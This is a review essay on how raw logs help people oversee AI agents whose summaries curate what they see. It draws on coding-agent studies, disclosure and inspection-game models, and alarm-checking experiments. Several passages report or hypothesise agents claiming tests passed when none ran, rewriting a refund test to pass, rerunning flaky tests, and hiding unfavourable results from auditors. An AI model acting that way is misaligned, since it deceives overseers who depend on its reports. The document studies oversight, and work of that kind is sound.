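# Raw Views as a Safeguard When AI Selects What Human Overseers See

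## What a curated view and a raw view are

People who supervise software, machines or AI systems (*overseers*) increasingly work from what an AI has selected for them. A *curated view* is what an overseer sees after an AI, the *curator*, has summarised, ranked, filtered or flagged the underlying records. A *raw view* is access to those records that does not depend on the curator's selection. The curator may or may not be the system being supervised. A raw view is one proposed safeguard against a curator that leaves out something important, because an overseer who has one can, in principle, find the missing item herself.

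Suppose a software engineer at an online shop asks an AI *agent*, a model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a terminal, to replace the shop's payment library overnight. By morning the agent has produced a 4,000-line log of the files it read and the commands it ran, and a *diff*, which lists the exact lines of code it added and removed. The engineer reads only the ten-line report that the agent wrote when it finished, which includes the line "All tests pass". This report is her curated view, and the agent is the curator of its own work. The log and the diff are her raw view, if she opens them.

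The imbalance in this example is ordinary. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined 5,851 sessions in which coding agents worked for real developers. The median session contained 59 actions and the median final report four claims, and on average a report referred to about one action in eleven. Much of that gap comes from the method, which matched each claim to at most one action, so four claims could cover at most four of the 59. The counts still show how much shorter a report is than the work it describes.

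### Summarising, ranking, filtering and flagging

Summarising replaces many records with a shorter text, which omits detail and anything the curator considered too minor to mention. Suppose the agent could not get a test of the refund function to pass, so it rewrote the test to accept any answer. The summary "All tests pass" would then be true, but it would be no evidence that the refund function works. A summary can also contain statements with no basis in the records.

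Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared the order of actions in the plan an agent stated beforehand, in its log and in its final report. When the agent kept to its plan, the report followed the log. The further the agent strayed from the plan, the more its report resembled the plan. The comparison uses six coarse types of action and usually only a handful of claims, so it cannot show that any single report is wrong. But the pattern is a concern for overseers, because they most need an accurate account when the work has not gone as intended.

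Ranking keeps every record but changes the order. If a review tool sorts 34 changed files by importance and puts the refund test 31st, a reader who stops after ten never reaches it. Filtering removes records. A tool that hides "routine" edits to tests would leave the rewritten test out of the engineer's diff, possibly with no sign that anything is missing. Flagging marks some records as needing attention. A missing flag can do more harm than a false one, which wastes time, because an unmarked file looks as if it has passed inspection.

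In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) distinguish highlighting from filtering. Highlighting picks out part of the information and leaves the rest visible, whereas filtering shows the operator only the selected items. Flagging and ranking are usually kinds of highlighting. A summary shown without the underlying records works like a filter.

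The same AI output can be used to highlight or to filter. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that marks suspect regions on a head scan and gives a probability of bleeding. This is highlighting, because the radiologist still sees the whole scan. If a hospital showed her only the scans above a certain probability, it would be filtering, and she could not catch a bleed that the tool had scored too low. Rayo and Murphy, in a poster on the design of data displays, observe that practice tends to move toward filtering: as computers do more processing to cope with larger data sets, less of the data reaches the operator.

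### Forms of a raw view

A raw view can stay permanently beside the summary. The engineer might keep the log open in a second window, where she can look at it with almost no effort. But she may still miss errors in the steps she sees. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin et al., 2026) reports three user studies with an agent that operates a computer. When the display listed the agent's steps with summaries between them, participants missed small errors that had large effects. A redesigned display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but it did not meaningfully affect their accuracy.

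More often the raw view sits behind a link or a key. Each line of the morning report might open the part of the log that supports it. *HANSEL* (2026), a paper on checking the work of web agents, points out that a user can verify an agent's summary of its process only by returning to the actual execution. If the interface presents source pages and execution traces separately, the user has to work out how they connect. Links save her that work, but they cover only what the report mentions. The report has no line about the rewritten refund test, so no link leads to it. And if a link opens only an excerpt that the agent picked, the engineer is still in the curated view, so she needs to be able to scroll past the excerpt into the rest of the log.

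A *random audit* selects actions to read at random. It suits recurring faults but does poorly with rare ones. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that 1,148 of 355,942 actions, about 0.3%, matched a pattern for irreversible commands such as recursive deletions. Someone who read 40 actions drawn at random from the full set would have roughly a one in eight chance of finding at least one match.

A *retained log* is a record that someone keeps and can search after the fact. Its advantage is that a single search of the whole collection for the pattern would find all 1,148 at once. *Monitor Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, the AI company Anthropic's guide to logging for its agent Cowork, describes an identifier that links every event following from a single prompt, so that a reader can reconstruct what the agent did in response. But people have to know what to search for, and nobody is likely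 to look for a rewritten refund test until refunds start to go wrong. A random audit may be the only way to find it sooner.

These forms also suit different timescales. A standing display helps with what Gaube and colleagues call real-time oversight, in which someone must correct a single output before it does harm. Retained logs and audits fit what they call systemic oversight, in which people look at behaviour over days or weeks and then retrain or redesign the system.

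### Code review, dashboards and news feeds

Code review paired a curated view with a raw one before AI agents existed. A programmer submits a *pull request*, a proposed change with a written description, and a reviewer decides whether to merge it. The description is the summary, the diff is the raw record, and an AI tool that comments on suspicious lines adds flags. The diff is raw compared with the description, but it covers only the code. If an engineer's AI agent deleted customer records from a database without changing any code, she would find the deletion only in the log.

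Monitoring dashboards involve several layers of selection. Anthropic lets organisations export three kinds of data from its coding agent, Claude Code: metrics over time, individual events and, optionally, traces, which connect the steps of a run. A manager watching a chart of sessions per day doesn't see individual commands. Layout matters even when the underlying run is available. In a test of *AgentGUI* (2026), an interface for watching long-running agents, eight participants took an average of 90 seconds to answer a question about a run with it, compared with 145 seconds with an existing dashboard. The sample was very small, and the test measured how quickly people found information they had been told to look for, which is easier than noticing a fault unprompted.

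A news feed ranks and filters posts, and the nearest thing to a raw view is a chronological list of everything from the accounts a reader follows. Even that list reflects her earlier choices about whom to follow. She oversees public affairs, or the platform, only in a loose sense. Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate, explicitly assigned activity that includes both monitoring and intervening. Nobody has assigned the feed reader to oversee anything, and she can intervene only by complaining, voting or leaving. Studies of feeds can therefore show how a change in selection alters what people see and think, but they provide much less evidence about whether an overseer would catch a system's mistakes.

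### Errors of omission and commission

Relying on a curated view can lead to two kinds of mistake, and the line "All tests pass" can cause either. If the agent weakened the refund test and left this out of its report, the engineer who releases the code makes an *omission error*, missing a problem because the curated view did not show it. If the agent never ran the tests, the line is false, and she makes a *commission error* by relying on it to release the code.

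False lines of this kind do occur. In one session that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked by hand, the agent reported that all tests passed, but its log contained only file reads and text searches. In another, the agent reported that it had pushed its changes to the shared repository, but the log contained no push. It is uncertain how common such claims are. The researchers also used a language model to judge claims, but its judgments agreed poorly with their own hand coding and tended to favor the agent, so they draw no conclusion from the overall rate.

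An overseer can test a claim in an alarm, diagnosis or summary by opening the raw records. This is called a *cross-check*, and one search for a test run would expose the false line. An omission leaves no claim to test, so the engineer can find the weakened refund test only by reading something that the report gave her no reason to read.

*Automation bias* is the habit of accepting an automated output instead of looking for evidence oneself. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) quotes an older definition, in which people use the output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". *Complacency* is checking an automated system less often than its error rate and the stakes warrant.

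An engineer who never opens the log is therefore not necessarily complacent. If her agent misreports one night in a thousand and an error takes an hour to undo, she may be right to leave the log closed on most mornings, depending on how much effort checking takes and how likely she is to find something. Sterz and colleagues similarly argue that it is rational to turn one's attention elsewhere when a system works reliably, but that a long run without bad consequences can lead to what the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness". An observer may be unable to tell sensible trust from carelessness, because the log stays closed in both cases.

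### Epistemic access

Sterz and colleagues argue that a person's oversight is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

- *Causal power*: she can change what the system does, or at least its effects. The engineer has this if she can refuse to merge the code.
- *Epistemic access*: she has sufficient knowledge of her decision situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which action would help.
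- *Self-control*: she can decide on a course of action and follow it through, which severe exhaustion would prevent.
- *Fitting intentions*: she wants to reduce the risk, and has no stronger motive for letting it pass.

Two later papers, written partly by the same researchers, adopt the same four conditions: *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) and *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025).

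A raw view mainly affects epistemic access. It does little for causal power if the agent has already deployed the new code and customers have lost money by morning. More data also doesn't always give a person more knowledge. Sterz and colleagues list both log files and the preselection of outputs among the things that can improve epistemic access, because a person with fewer cases to review may understand them better. In their example of preselection, a hiring tool sets aside the applicants whom an AI has obviously evaluated fairly, which leaves far fewer for a person to review.

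Faas and colleagues held workshops that suggest what happens without any selection. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for two exercises with 41 student answers each, or about 15 seconds an answer. They often tried to check every test, which they found ineffective and frustrating.

Overseers need a raw view so that they can check whether the selection is any good, which doesn't require reading everything. The person with the hiring tool cannot tell from the remaining applications whether the tool wrongly set others aside, so she has to look at some of those it removed.

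Where the data go first also matters. Ditz and colleagues, who treat oversight as a security problem, model the overseer's support software as separate from the AI system. In their diagram, the AI system sends operational data to the overseer, who passes them to the software and receives advice in return. They note that the data could equally go straight to the software, since this would create no new crossing between levels of privilege. That may be right for their purpose, but the choice makes a large difference to the overseer's epistemic access. An overseer who receives the data first has the records before any software has selected from them. If the data go straight to the software, she has only what it returns, unless someone also builds a raw view.

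### The log as a product of choices

A raw record also depends on what someone decided to log. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of a shared standard for recording what software does, set out what a log of calls to an AI model should contain. They require the type of operation and the name of the provider, and recommend details such as the number of tokens, the units of text that a model processes. They make the model's input and output text and the developer's instructions opt-in, warning that such text is likely to contain sensitive information. Even when this text is logged, the logging tool may let users filter or truncate it. From a log with only the default fields, the engineer could learn that her agent called a model 900 times overnight and how much text each call involved, but not what the text said.

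Anthropic's Cowork has a similar default. Exported events contain only metadata unless an administrator turns on prompts and tool details. Changes to the export settings apply only to sessions that start afterwards. If an organisation restricts network traffic and has not approved the log collector's address, the exported data are lost without warning, so a gap in the log may mean either that the agent did nothing or that the record never arrived.

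Some of what a log contains may already be a summary. A *reasoning trace* is the text a model writes while working towards an answer, and an overseer might read it to learn why the agent changed the refund test. Only 670 of the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied contained any such text. Its median length was 40 characters, which they take as a sign that the logs held condensed reasoning and not the original. The list of actions is better evidence, because the software around the agent, not the agent itself, records each tool call as it happens. With a complete log, the engineer can establish that the agent edited the refund test at two in the morning, but she may still have to guess why.

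## Formal models of checking behind a summary

Checking an AI agent's log takes an engineer time and usually reveals nothing wrong. Economists, statisticians and engineers have worked out when such checks are worth the time, mostly in settings without AI, for people such as buyers, judges, tax inspectors and pilots. Their models differ most in where the faults in a summary come from. In some, faults are accidents that occur at a steady rate. In others, whoever writes the summary benefits from what the reader does next and chooses the contents accordingly. The advice for an overseer differs considerably between the two cases, and it is often unclear which one applies to an AI agent.

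### The decision to look

Suppose the engineer has read her morning report and is deciding whether to open the log. Let p be the probability that the report hides a problem, d the probability that she would find the problem if she looked, H the harm she would avoid by finding it, and c the cost of looking. On average, looking saves her p·d·H, so it pays when

c < p·d·H

Suppose half an hour with the log costs $30, she would find half of the problems in it, and each one she found would save $10,000. Reading the log is then worthwhile when p exceeds 30/(0.5 × 10,000), or 0.6%. At a p of 1% the expected saving is $50, so she should read it, but at 0.1% the saving is only $5 and she should spend the time on something else.

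She should therefore check less as the agent improves. Over 1,000 nights with p at 1%, there are ten problems. She checks every morning, finds five and misses five. If a better agent brings p down to 0.5%, checking costs more than it saves, so she stops and misses all five problems that occur. The number of undetected problems hasn't changed, but she is better off by the $30,000 she no longer spends on checking. Anyone who counted only the failures would see no improvement and might blame her for not looking.

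Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who studied how people supervise automation, objected to this kind of blame in 2000. They argued that a missed signal does not by itself show complacency, because an operator with several things to watch will miss some signals even if she divides her attention as well as possible. To call her complacent, one has to work out how often an ideal operator would look and show that she looks less often. They added that so-called complacent behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design", in a passage quoted in *Complacency*, an Aerossurance article on accident investigation.

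*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies a test of this kind to earlier data from a flight simulation in which automation handled one of several tasks. Participants with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it inefficiently, but they became more efficient over time, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they had grown complacent. The model also found that the best sampling strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, which seems to contradict the inequality above. The two may be compatible if a glance at a gauge takes so little effort, compared with half an hour spent reading a log, that it is worthwhile at every level of reliability.

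Some evidence suggests that people respond to reliability in roughly the way that would be best under the inequality. *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2010) reported an experiment with 56 people in a simulated chemical plant, where an alarm flagged containers that might need repair. Participants had no raw data to check the alarm against. The share of true alarms ranged from 10% to 90% between groups, and participants gained two points for a right response and lost two for a wrong one. With those payoffs, the best policy is to act on every alarm if more than half are true and on none if fewer than half are. When 70% or 90% of alarms were true, participants acted on more than nine in ten. With less reliable alarms, the share they acted on was about the same as the share they believed to be true, which is worse than ignoring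 them all. In both cases, participants' estimates of reliability predicted what they did, and their stated trust in the system did not explain the link.

On this model, reliance is excessive when an overseer leaves the log closed although p·d·H is greater than c. The safety researcher Gemma Innes-Jones, whose work Aerossurance describes, distinguishes two ways people come to take such risks. They may not perceive the risk, or they may perceive it and tolerate it. An engineer who thinks p is 0.1% when it is 2% needs better information. But if she knows p is 2% and customers bear nine tenths of the $10,000, opening the log is worthwhile for her only if p exceeds 6%, and better information won't change that. She can rationally leave it closed even though her reliance is excessive once customers' losses are counted.

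Someone who never opens the log can easily misjudge p, because she learns about hidden problems only when they cause trouble later. Even if she does open it, each check finds only half the problems, so she would need to check on about 1,000 mornings and find nothing to be 95% confident, from her checks alone, that p was below 0.6%. The inequality therefore undervalues early checks, which also help her judge whether later ones are worth making.

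A cheaper check can lower the threshold even if it is less thorough. A two-minute search of the log for test runs costs $2 and is worth doing whenever p exceeds 0.1%, even if it would find only one problem in five.

### Silence as bad news

Suppose now that the curator behaves as though it wanted the engineer to merge the code, perhaps because its developer rewarded it during training whenever a reviewer approved its work. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, studied a salesman in a similar position. He has several pieces of data about his product and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them, and the buyer can tell when he is withholding something. Milgrom proved that in equilibrium the buyer assumes the worst about whatever is missing, and that the salesman does best by disclosing everything. Milgrom credited Sanford Grossman (1981) with essentially the same argument.

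*Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) sets out the reasoning for firms with good or bad news. Suppose an agent tests its own code and gets a score from one to five. An agent with a five will report it. The engineer can then infer that silence means four or less, so an agent with a four does better to report it than to let her assume the score is lower. The same goes for a three and then a two, until silence can only mean a one. If an overseer could count on this, she would hardly need a raw view, because she could list everything the report should contain and consistently treat each missing item as a failure.

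Scepticism helps a reader less when she cannot take in everything. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can absorb only k of the N pieces of data, and found an equilibrium in which the salesman shows the k most favourable. Suppose the agent has run ten tests, each with a score anywhere from 0 to 100, and the report has room for three. The best three scores average about 82, though the true average is 50. A reader who knows that there were ten tests and that she is seeing the best can correct for this. The lowest score shown is typically about 73, so the seven hidden scores below it average about 36, and she can estimate the overall average as 50. But this corrects only the average. She still doesn't know which tests went badly, and the refund test may be one of them.

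As Milgrom himself pointed out, the result depends on the strong assumption that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." He suggested a model in which the amount of data the salesman holds is random and unverifiable, but left it for others to develop. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) studied this problem for managers who may or may not have a forecast of their firm's earnings. If investors don't know whether a manager has a forecast, a manager with a bad one can stay silent and be mistaken for a manager who has none.

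Suppose, for example, that the agent runs a load test on half of all nights, chosen at random, and that scores from 0 to 100 are equally likely. The engineer doesn't know which nights the test ran. In equilibrium, the agent reports any score above about 41 and conceals the rest. When the engineer sees no score, either no test ran, and her best guess would be 50, or the agent concealed a score, and her best guess would be about 21. Weighting these by their probabilities gives her an estimate of about 41, so an agent with a score of 30 gains by concealing it. If the agent ran the test on nine nights out of ten, a missing score would be more suspicious, and the agent would conceal only scores below about 24.

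The engineer doesn't need to see the scores to stop this. She only needs a record that the test ran. If the agent then doesn't report the score, she can again infer that it was bad, so Milgrom's argument applies. Even a sparse log can therefore be useful if it lists every test and the agent cannot edit it. A full raw view matters more when the engineer cannot anticipate what the agent might have found. She can ask for a missing load test, but she is unlikely to ask whether the agent rewrote the refund test.

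### True reports from chosen tests

A curator can also mislead without concealing any result, by choosing what to find out. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and values both equally. The prosecutor and the judge agree that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides what to investigate, and the law requires him to report the full outcome truthfully.

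Of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. With no investigation the judge acquits them all, and with a perfect one she convicts the 30 who are guilty. The prosecutor gets the most convictions from an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. A judge who sees an incriminating result knows that the defendant is as likely to be guilty as not. That is just enough for her to convict (the model breaks ties in the prosecutor's favour), so she convicts 60 people, half of them innocent. She does this even though she knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation and why. She gets 70 of the 100 verdicts right, no more than if she had acquitted everyone without an investigation.

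In software, the agent might choose a test suite that any working refund function passes but that many broken ones also pass. "All tests pass" would then be true, and the agent would have left nothing out. The engineer would need to read the tests to find the weakness.

In the original model, the judge sees which investigation the prosecutor chose, and the prosecutor must report the result. Arieli and Stewart (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, drop both requirements. Their sender privately runs tests, without the receiver knowing how many, and chooses which results to disclose, but he cannot forge any. They prove that under fairly general conditions he can do exactly as well as a sender who has committed to full disclosure.

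One of their examples concerns a product that is equally likely to be good or bad, and a buyer who adopts it only if she is at least 75% sure that it is good. The seller has a 1/2 chance of being able to run one test, a 1/4 chance of two, a 1/8 chance of three, and so on. He picks a test that a good product always passes and a bad one passes 20% of the time. A pass from a single run would make the buyer 83% sure that the product is good. But the seller repeats the test as often as he can and shows her one pass if he gets any, which lets a bad product through a third of the time. She allows for this, lowers her confidence to exactly 75%, and adopts. An agent that reruns an unreliable test until it passes, and then reports the pass, behaves in the same way. If the buyer saw a log of every run of the same test, she would reject any product that had ever failed, and a bad one would get through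 only one time in nine.

A raw view can also change what the curator chooses to show. If the judge in the earlier example could learn the truth about any defendant at a cost of one tenth of what a correct verdict is worth to her, she would do so whenever she was less than 90% sure either way. The prosecutor then does best with an investigation that incriminates the 30 guilty defendants and only about three innocent ones, which leaves her 90% sure that an incriminated defendant is guilty. Convictions fall from 60 to about 33, and wrongful convictions from 30 to about three. In this version of the example, the raw view improves the summary even though the judge never opens it, because the prosecutor expects her to look if his evidence is weak.

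However, *Optimal and Robust Disclosure of Public Information* (2022) cites models by Bizzotto and colleagues and by Matysková and Montes in which a receiver can acquire more information after the sender's signal, and this option can leave both worse off. This might happen, for example, if the sender says less and the receiver has to spend resources to learn the rest.

### The inspection game

Inspection games add a penalty. Analysts have used them for arms control, tax auditing and fare dodging, where an inspector with limited resources faces someone who might gain by breaking the rules. Suppose an agent gains g by hiding a problem if nobody catches it, and loses L if somebody does. The engineer checks with probability q and finds a hidden problem with probability d when she checks. Hiding then brings (1 − q·d)·g − q·d·L on average, and this is zero or less when

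q·d ≥ g/(g + L)

With g = 1 and L = 9, the chance of detection must be at least 10%. If d is 0.5, she has to check at least 20% of the time. If d is only 0.05, hiding is still worthwhile even if she checks every night, and she needs either a larger penalty or a log she can read better.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers an auditor who inspects eight of a company's 20 controls on how it handles data, and who spots a deficiency in an inspected control with probability 0.8. The chance of catching a given deficient control is 0.8 × 8/20, or 32%, in one audit and about 69% over three annual audits. The text concludes that raising the probability of spotting a deficiency in an inspected control, for instance with automated checks, or aiming inspections at likely deficiencies is better than hiring more auditors.

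The engineer's own incentives complicate matters. If she checks often enough that hiding doesn't pay, a calculating agent stops hiding, and p falls to zero. By the first inequality she should then stop checking, and once she stops, hiding pays again. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, analyse this circle for an AI that produces answers, the solver, and another that decides whether to audit them. In the typical case the only equilibrium is a mixture, in which the solver misbehaves some of the time and the auditor audits some of the time. This equilibrium is generally not stable, so models in training need not settle there, which is the researchers' reason for adjusting the rewards as training goes on. If R is the gap between the solver's reward for good behaviour and its punishment, and Ω is its gain from misbehaving, then at the equilibrium

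audit rate = Ω/R

The solver keeps Ω in this version even if the auditor catches it, so the formula differs slightly from the one above. The equilibrium share of good behaviour depends on what the auditor gains and loses, not on R. If the auditor gains 10 from a catch, loses 1 per audit and loses nothing extra from false alarms, the solver behaves well 90% of the time. With Ω = 1, doubling R from 5 to 10 cuts the audit rate from 20% to 10% but doesn't change the rate of misbehaviour. Halving the auditor's loss per audit cuts misbehaviour from 10% to 5%. If overseers behave like this auditor, making the raw view easier to use does more good than making the penalties harsher.

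An inspector can escape the circle by announcing a strategy and committing to it, which Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) call leadership in *Inspection games*. In *Recursive inspection games*, Von Stengel (2016) found that when she has a limited number of inspections to spread over a longer period, committing to a randomised schedule makes the other side act legally for as long as inspections remain. The engineer would let a random number decide each night whether she reads the log, and stick to it even when months go by without a finding. Under the assumptions of this game, p is low only because she makes those checks, even though they look wasteful by the first inequality. It would also be wise not to let the agent learn that she has used up the month's checks.

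Whether deterrence applies to an AI system depends on what it could gain or lose. Agarwal and colleagues call a behaviour "incentivized" if training makes it more likely, whether or not the model reasons about rewards. In that sense, deterrence could apply to a model that is still in training if the results of the checks affect its rewards. They tried this with two small coding models, a solver and an auditor that wrote tests meant to break the solver's code. Wrong solutions fell from 62% to 29% of all samples when a controller kept adjusting the rewards, but stayed at around 60% with fixed rewards. Each figure comes from a single training run. On a different set of problems, the solver was still wrong less often, but partly because it declined to answer much more often. The experiment concerned wrong answers, not concealed ones. Training also reinforces whatever the checks fail to catch,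 so a weak auditor could teach a model to hide things better.

Deterrence applies less well to a deployed model with fixed weights. If the engineer catches it concealing a fault, it will do the same next time, unless it can remember the episode, or can reason about the chance of a check and prefers to avoid the consequences. Deterrence doesn't apply to honest mistakes, since an agent gains nothing by misreading its own log. It may apply best to the company that supplies the curator, which can lose customers over a concealed fault and can retrain the model to prevent the next one.

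### Random samples and chosen samples

An overseer can sample at random without knowing what the curator wants. Suppose an agent has processed 10,000 refunds and got 20 of them wrong. If the engineer reads 150 at random, she has about a 26% chance of finding at least one error (1 − 0.998^150). To raise that to 95%, she would have to read about 1,390. These figures assume that she recognises every error she reads. If she recognises only half, she would have to read about 2,800 to have the same 95% chance.

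Repeated sampling makes recurring faults much more likely to be found. If the agent gets 20 refunds wrong in every weekly batch of 10,000, and she reads 150 from each batch, she has a 95% chance of finding at least one error within ten weeks. If it makes only one disastrous refund, she has a 1.5% chance of reading it that week, and later samples won't help because they are drawn from other batches.

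She can do better by looking where errors are likely. Suppose half the errors are among the 1,000 largest refunds. If she reads 150 of those at random, she has about an 80% chance of finding at least one error. But she would never see an error in a smaller refund, so it makes sense to keep part of the sample for the rest.

None of these figures holds if the curator picks the sample. It could give the engineer 9,980 records, or 99.8% of the refunds, without including an error, and reading them all would prove nothing about the other 20. This can happen even if the curator isn't scheming. If it leaves out records it classifies as routine, and it misclassifies the faulty refunds for the same reason it got them wrong, the sample will miss its mistakes. The same applies if the engineer draws at random from a list the curator has already filtered. She must draw from the full set of records, and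 any rule that directs her to the large refunds should come from her or another source that doesn't share the curator's blind spots.

### Conditions for a useful raw view

Together, the models imply six conditions under which a raw view preserves oversight. The records must be complete and unaltered, and the overseer must be able to understand them. Someone or something other than the curator must choose which ones she reads. She must read them, and she must have the power to act on what she finds.

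The conditions must all hold for a check to prevent harm, so strength in one does little to make up for weakness in another, and if any one never holds, the check prevents nothing. Suppose 90% of problems leave a trace in the log, the engineer reads the log on a random 30% of nights, she recognises half of the traces she reads, and she is in time to prevent the harm in 80% of those cases. If these chances are independent, she prevents 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8, or about 11%, of the harmful problems. Perfect logging would raise this only to 12%, while reading the log every night would raise it to 36%.

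Besides results, a complete record has to cover failed attempts and the choice of tests, which are where Arieli and Stewart's seller and the prosecutor gain their advantage. It need not include every detail. For some purposes, as in the load test example, a list of which tests ran is enough. An even more basic requirement is that nobody has altered the records. In the disclosure and persuasion models, the sender can be selective but cannot forge anything, and the reader's scepticism works only because of that. An agent that can write to its own log may be able to forge its evidence, in which case both the summary and the log are curated and the engineer has no raw view.

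In the formulas, d represents understanding. If the engineer can open a log but not follow it, d is near zero, so looking is not worthwhile under the first inequality and there is no deterrent in the inspection game. Extra records can also lower d if routine events make the important one hard to find. Good search tools and a readable layout can raise d, as long as the curator doesn't decide what they show.

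How much the overseer has to read depends on where the faults come from. If the curator responds to incentives, a credible threat to read some of the records may be enough, as with the judge who could investigate but never does. A threat doesn't prevent accidental faults, and each one stays hidden until someone reads the record of it. If a company provides raw logs but nobody opens them, it is therefore relying on its curator to respond to the possibility of being checked, as the prosecutor does. If the curator's faults are mostly blind spots, the unread logs won't help until after the damage is done.

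The overseer's power to act determines H, the harm that looking can still prevent. If half of the $10,000 has gone by the time the engineer reads the log, looking is worthwhile only when p exceeds 1.2%. If all of it has gone, looking is worthwhile only for what she learns for next time. *The Oversight Game* (2025) models an extreme case. At each step, an AI agent either acts on its own or asks, while a human chooses either to trust it or to oversee it. Oversight takes effect only if the agent asks and the human oversees. The human cannot override the agent when it acts on its own, so safety depends on the agent's willingness to submit to oversight. Even a perfect log of everything the agent did would not let the human stop the actions it takes on its own.

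## Laboratory experiments with operators who can check an alarm or diagnosis

The formal models are used to calculate when an overseer should open the raw records. Psychologists have tested when people actually do, mostly with alarms and diagnostic programs far simpler than today's AI systems. One group in Berlin ran many of these experiments, putting students in charge of simulated chemical plants and spacecraft. Like the engineer with her morning report, the participants could accept the system's output or spend time looking at the data behind it.

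### Predictive values

Two numbers describe how far an overseer can rely on an alarm. The *positive predictive value* is the share of alarms that are true, and the *negative predictive value* is the share of silences that are right:

positive predictive value = true alarms / all alarms

negative predictive value = correct silences / all silences

How often an alarm's warnings are true and how often its silence is correct both depend on how common faults are, as well as on how good the alarm is. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, used an alarm that caught 80% of the faulty containers in a simulated chemical plant but also went off for 40% of the good ones. Suppose five containers in 100 are faulty. The alarm goes off for four of them and for 38 of the 95 good ones, so only four of its 42 warnings, about 10%, are true.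 It stays silent for the other 58 containers, and 57 of those, or 98%, are fine. If 81 containers in 100 are faulty, about 90% of the same alarm's warnings are true, but only 41% of the containers it stays silent for are fine.

The researchers varied the number of faulty containers to create five groups. The alarms were equally good at telling faulty containers from sound ones in every group, but 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of them were true, depending on the group.

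### Alarms with and without raw data

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek ran four experiments with a total of 256 students. A container arrived about every ten seconds with a red or green light from the alarm, and participants could send it for rework or let it pass. Meanwhile, they did sums to keep the plant supplied with chemicals. They gained or lost two points with each decision about a container, and their pay depended partly on their points. Participants first practised on 100 containers, with a buzzer after every mistake, and then saw the alarm's true record, so they had little need to guess its predictive values.

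The first experiment, in which participants had no raw data to check, appears to be the one that Wiczorek and Manzey described in 2010. Individuals responded very differently, which the averages do not show. Of the 35 people whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored at least 90% of them, three obeyed nearly all of them, and the other 16 obeyed some and ignored others.

In the second experiment, 80 people could check a container by opening an image of the heat inside it, which always showed whether the container was faulty. This took about eight seconds, during which they could not work on the sums. In the third experiment, 60 people had to look at two measurements to check a container, which took about 14 seconds. The fourth, also with 60 people, added another task, opening and closing valves to replace coolant. The table shows each group's most common response to an alarm.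 "Obeyed" means that participants sent the container for rework without checking it.

| True alarms | No raw data | Eight-second check | 14-second check | Extra task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Ignored | Checked | Checked | Ignored |
| 30% | Ignored | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| 50% | Evenly split | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| 70% | Obeyed | Checked | Checked | Obeyed |
| 90% | Obeyed | Obeyed | Obeyed | Obeyed |

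With access to raw data, people almost stopped ignoring unreliable alarms. In the second experiment, only two of the 32 people whose alarms were true 10% or 30% of the time ignored more than half of them. When people could check the data, those with less reliable alarms also made better decisions. The 10% and 30% groups made the right decision after 98% and 95% of alarms, compared with 82% and 87% for the 70% and 90% groups, because the latter more often obeyed alarms without checking.

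The researchers had expected people to check most when an alarm was as likely to be true as false, and to ignore alarms that were nearly always false. They call the result "over-checking", but it was not very wasteful under the game's payoffs. The three groups with the least reliable alarms completed about 14 fewer orders of chemicals per 100 containers than the same groups in the first experiment, which lost them 21 points. Someone who ignored all 42 alarms in the 10% group would have been wrong about four containers, and getting those four right was worth 16 points. The 30% group had about 14 true alarms, so checking was clearly worthwhile there.

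Making each check take nearly twice as long reduced checking only slightly. Only three of the 60 people in the third experiment ignored more than 80% of their alarms. The extra task had a larger effect. When 10% of alarms were true, participants now ignored most alarms, and three of the 12 people in that group ignored more than 90%, though they could still open the raw data. When 70% were true, participants obeyed most alarms without checking. These comparisons are between separate experiments with different participants, but they suggest that overseers may not use a raw view if they have too much else to do, even if each check is quick.

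### Checks while the alarm is silent

To find a fault that the alarm had missed, participants had to check a container with a green light.

Participants rarely checked green lights when misses were rare. In the second experiment, participants whose green lights were right 98% of the time checked almost none of them, so nearly every fault the alarm missed went undetected. When green lights were right 93% of the time, participants checked about 40% of them, but only about 9% with the extra task. Even in the group where 28% of green lights were wrong, participants with the extra task checked only about 30% of all green lights.

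Participants seemed more willing to check an alarm than a green light when the chance of a fault was similar. With the extra task, checking was the most common response to alarms that had a 30% chance of being true, but participants checked fewer than a third of green lights that had a 28% chance of hiding a fault. With only the original tasks, they checked almost every alarm that had a 10% chance of being true, but about 40% of green lights that had a 7% chance of being wrong. The longer check also discouraged checking of green lights more clearly than checking of alarms. An overseer who behaves like this will test a curator's warnings far more thoroughly than its omissions.

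Without raw data, people could respond to unreliable green lights only by overriding them. In the first experiment's group with the least reliable green lights, 59% of the containers given a green light were faulty, so the best policy was to send every container with a green light for rework. Only two of the ten people in the group came close to doing so.

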